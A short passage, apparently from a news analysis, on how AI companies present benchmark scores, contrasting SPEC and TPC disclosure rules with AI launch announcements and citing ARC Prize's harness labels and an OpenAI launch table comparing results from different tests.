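The defence works better for benchmarks in general than for the way companies present them. Independent testers can repeat a public test, but they can't correct every misleading comparison before newspapers report it. SPEC and the TPC required computer hardware sellers to disclose how they had obtained their results, whereas AI companies mostly set their own rules for announcements. Chen would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score, and Chollet accepted special settings on the condition that testers report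 them along with the cost. ARC Prize now labels the harness beside each ARC-AGI-3 result on its leaderboard. If OpenAI's launch table had included the same labels, readers could have seen at once that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different tests.
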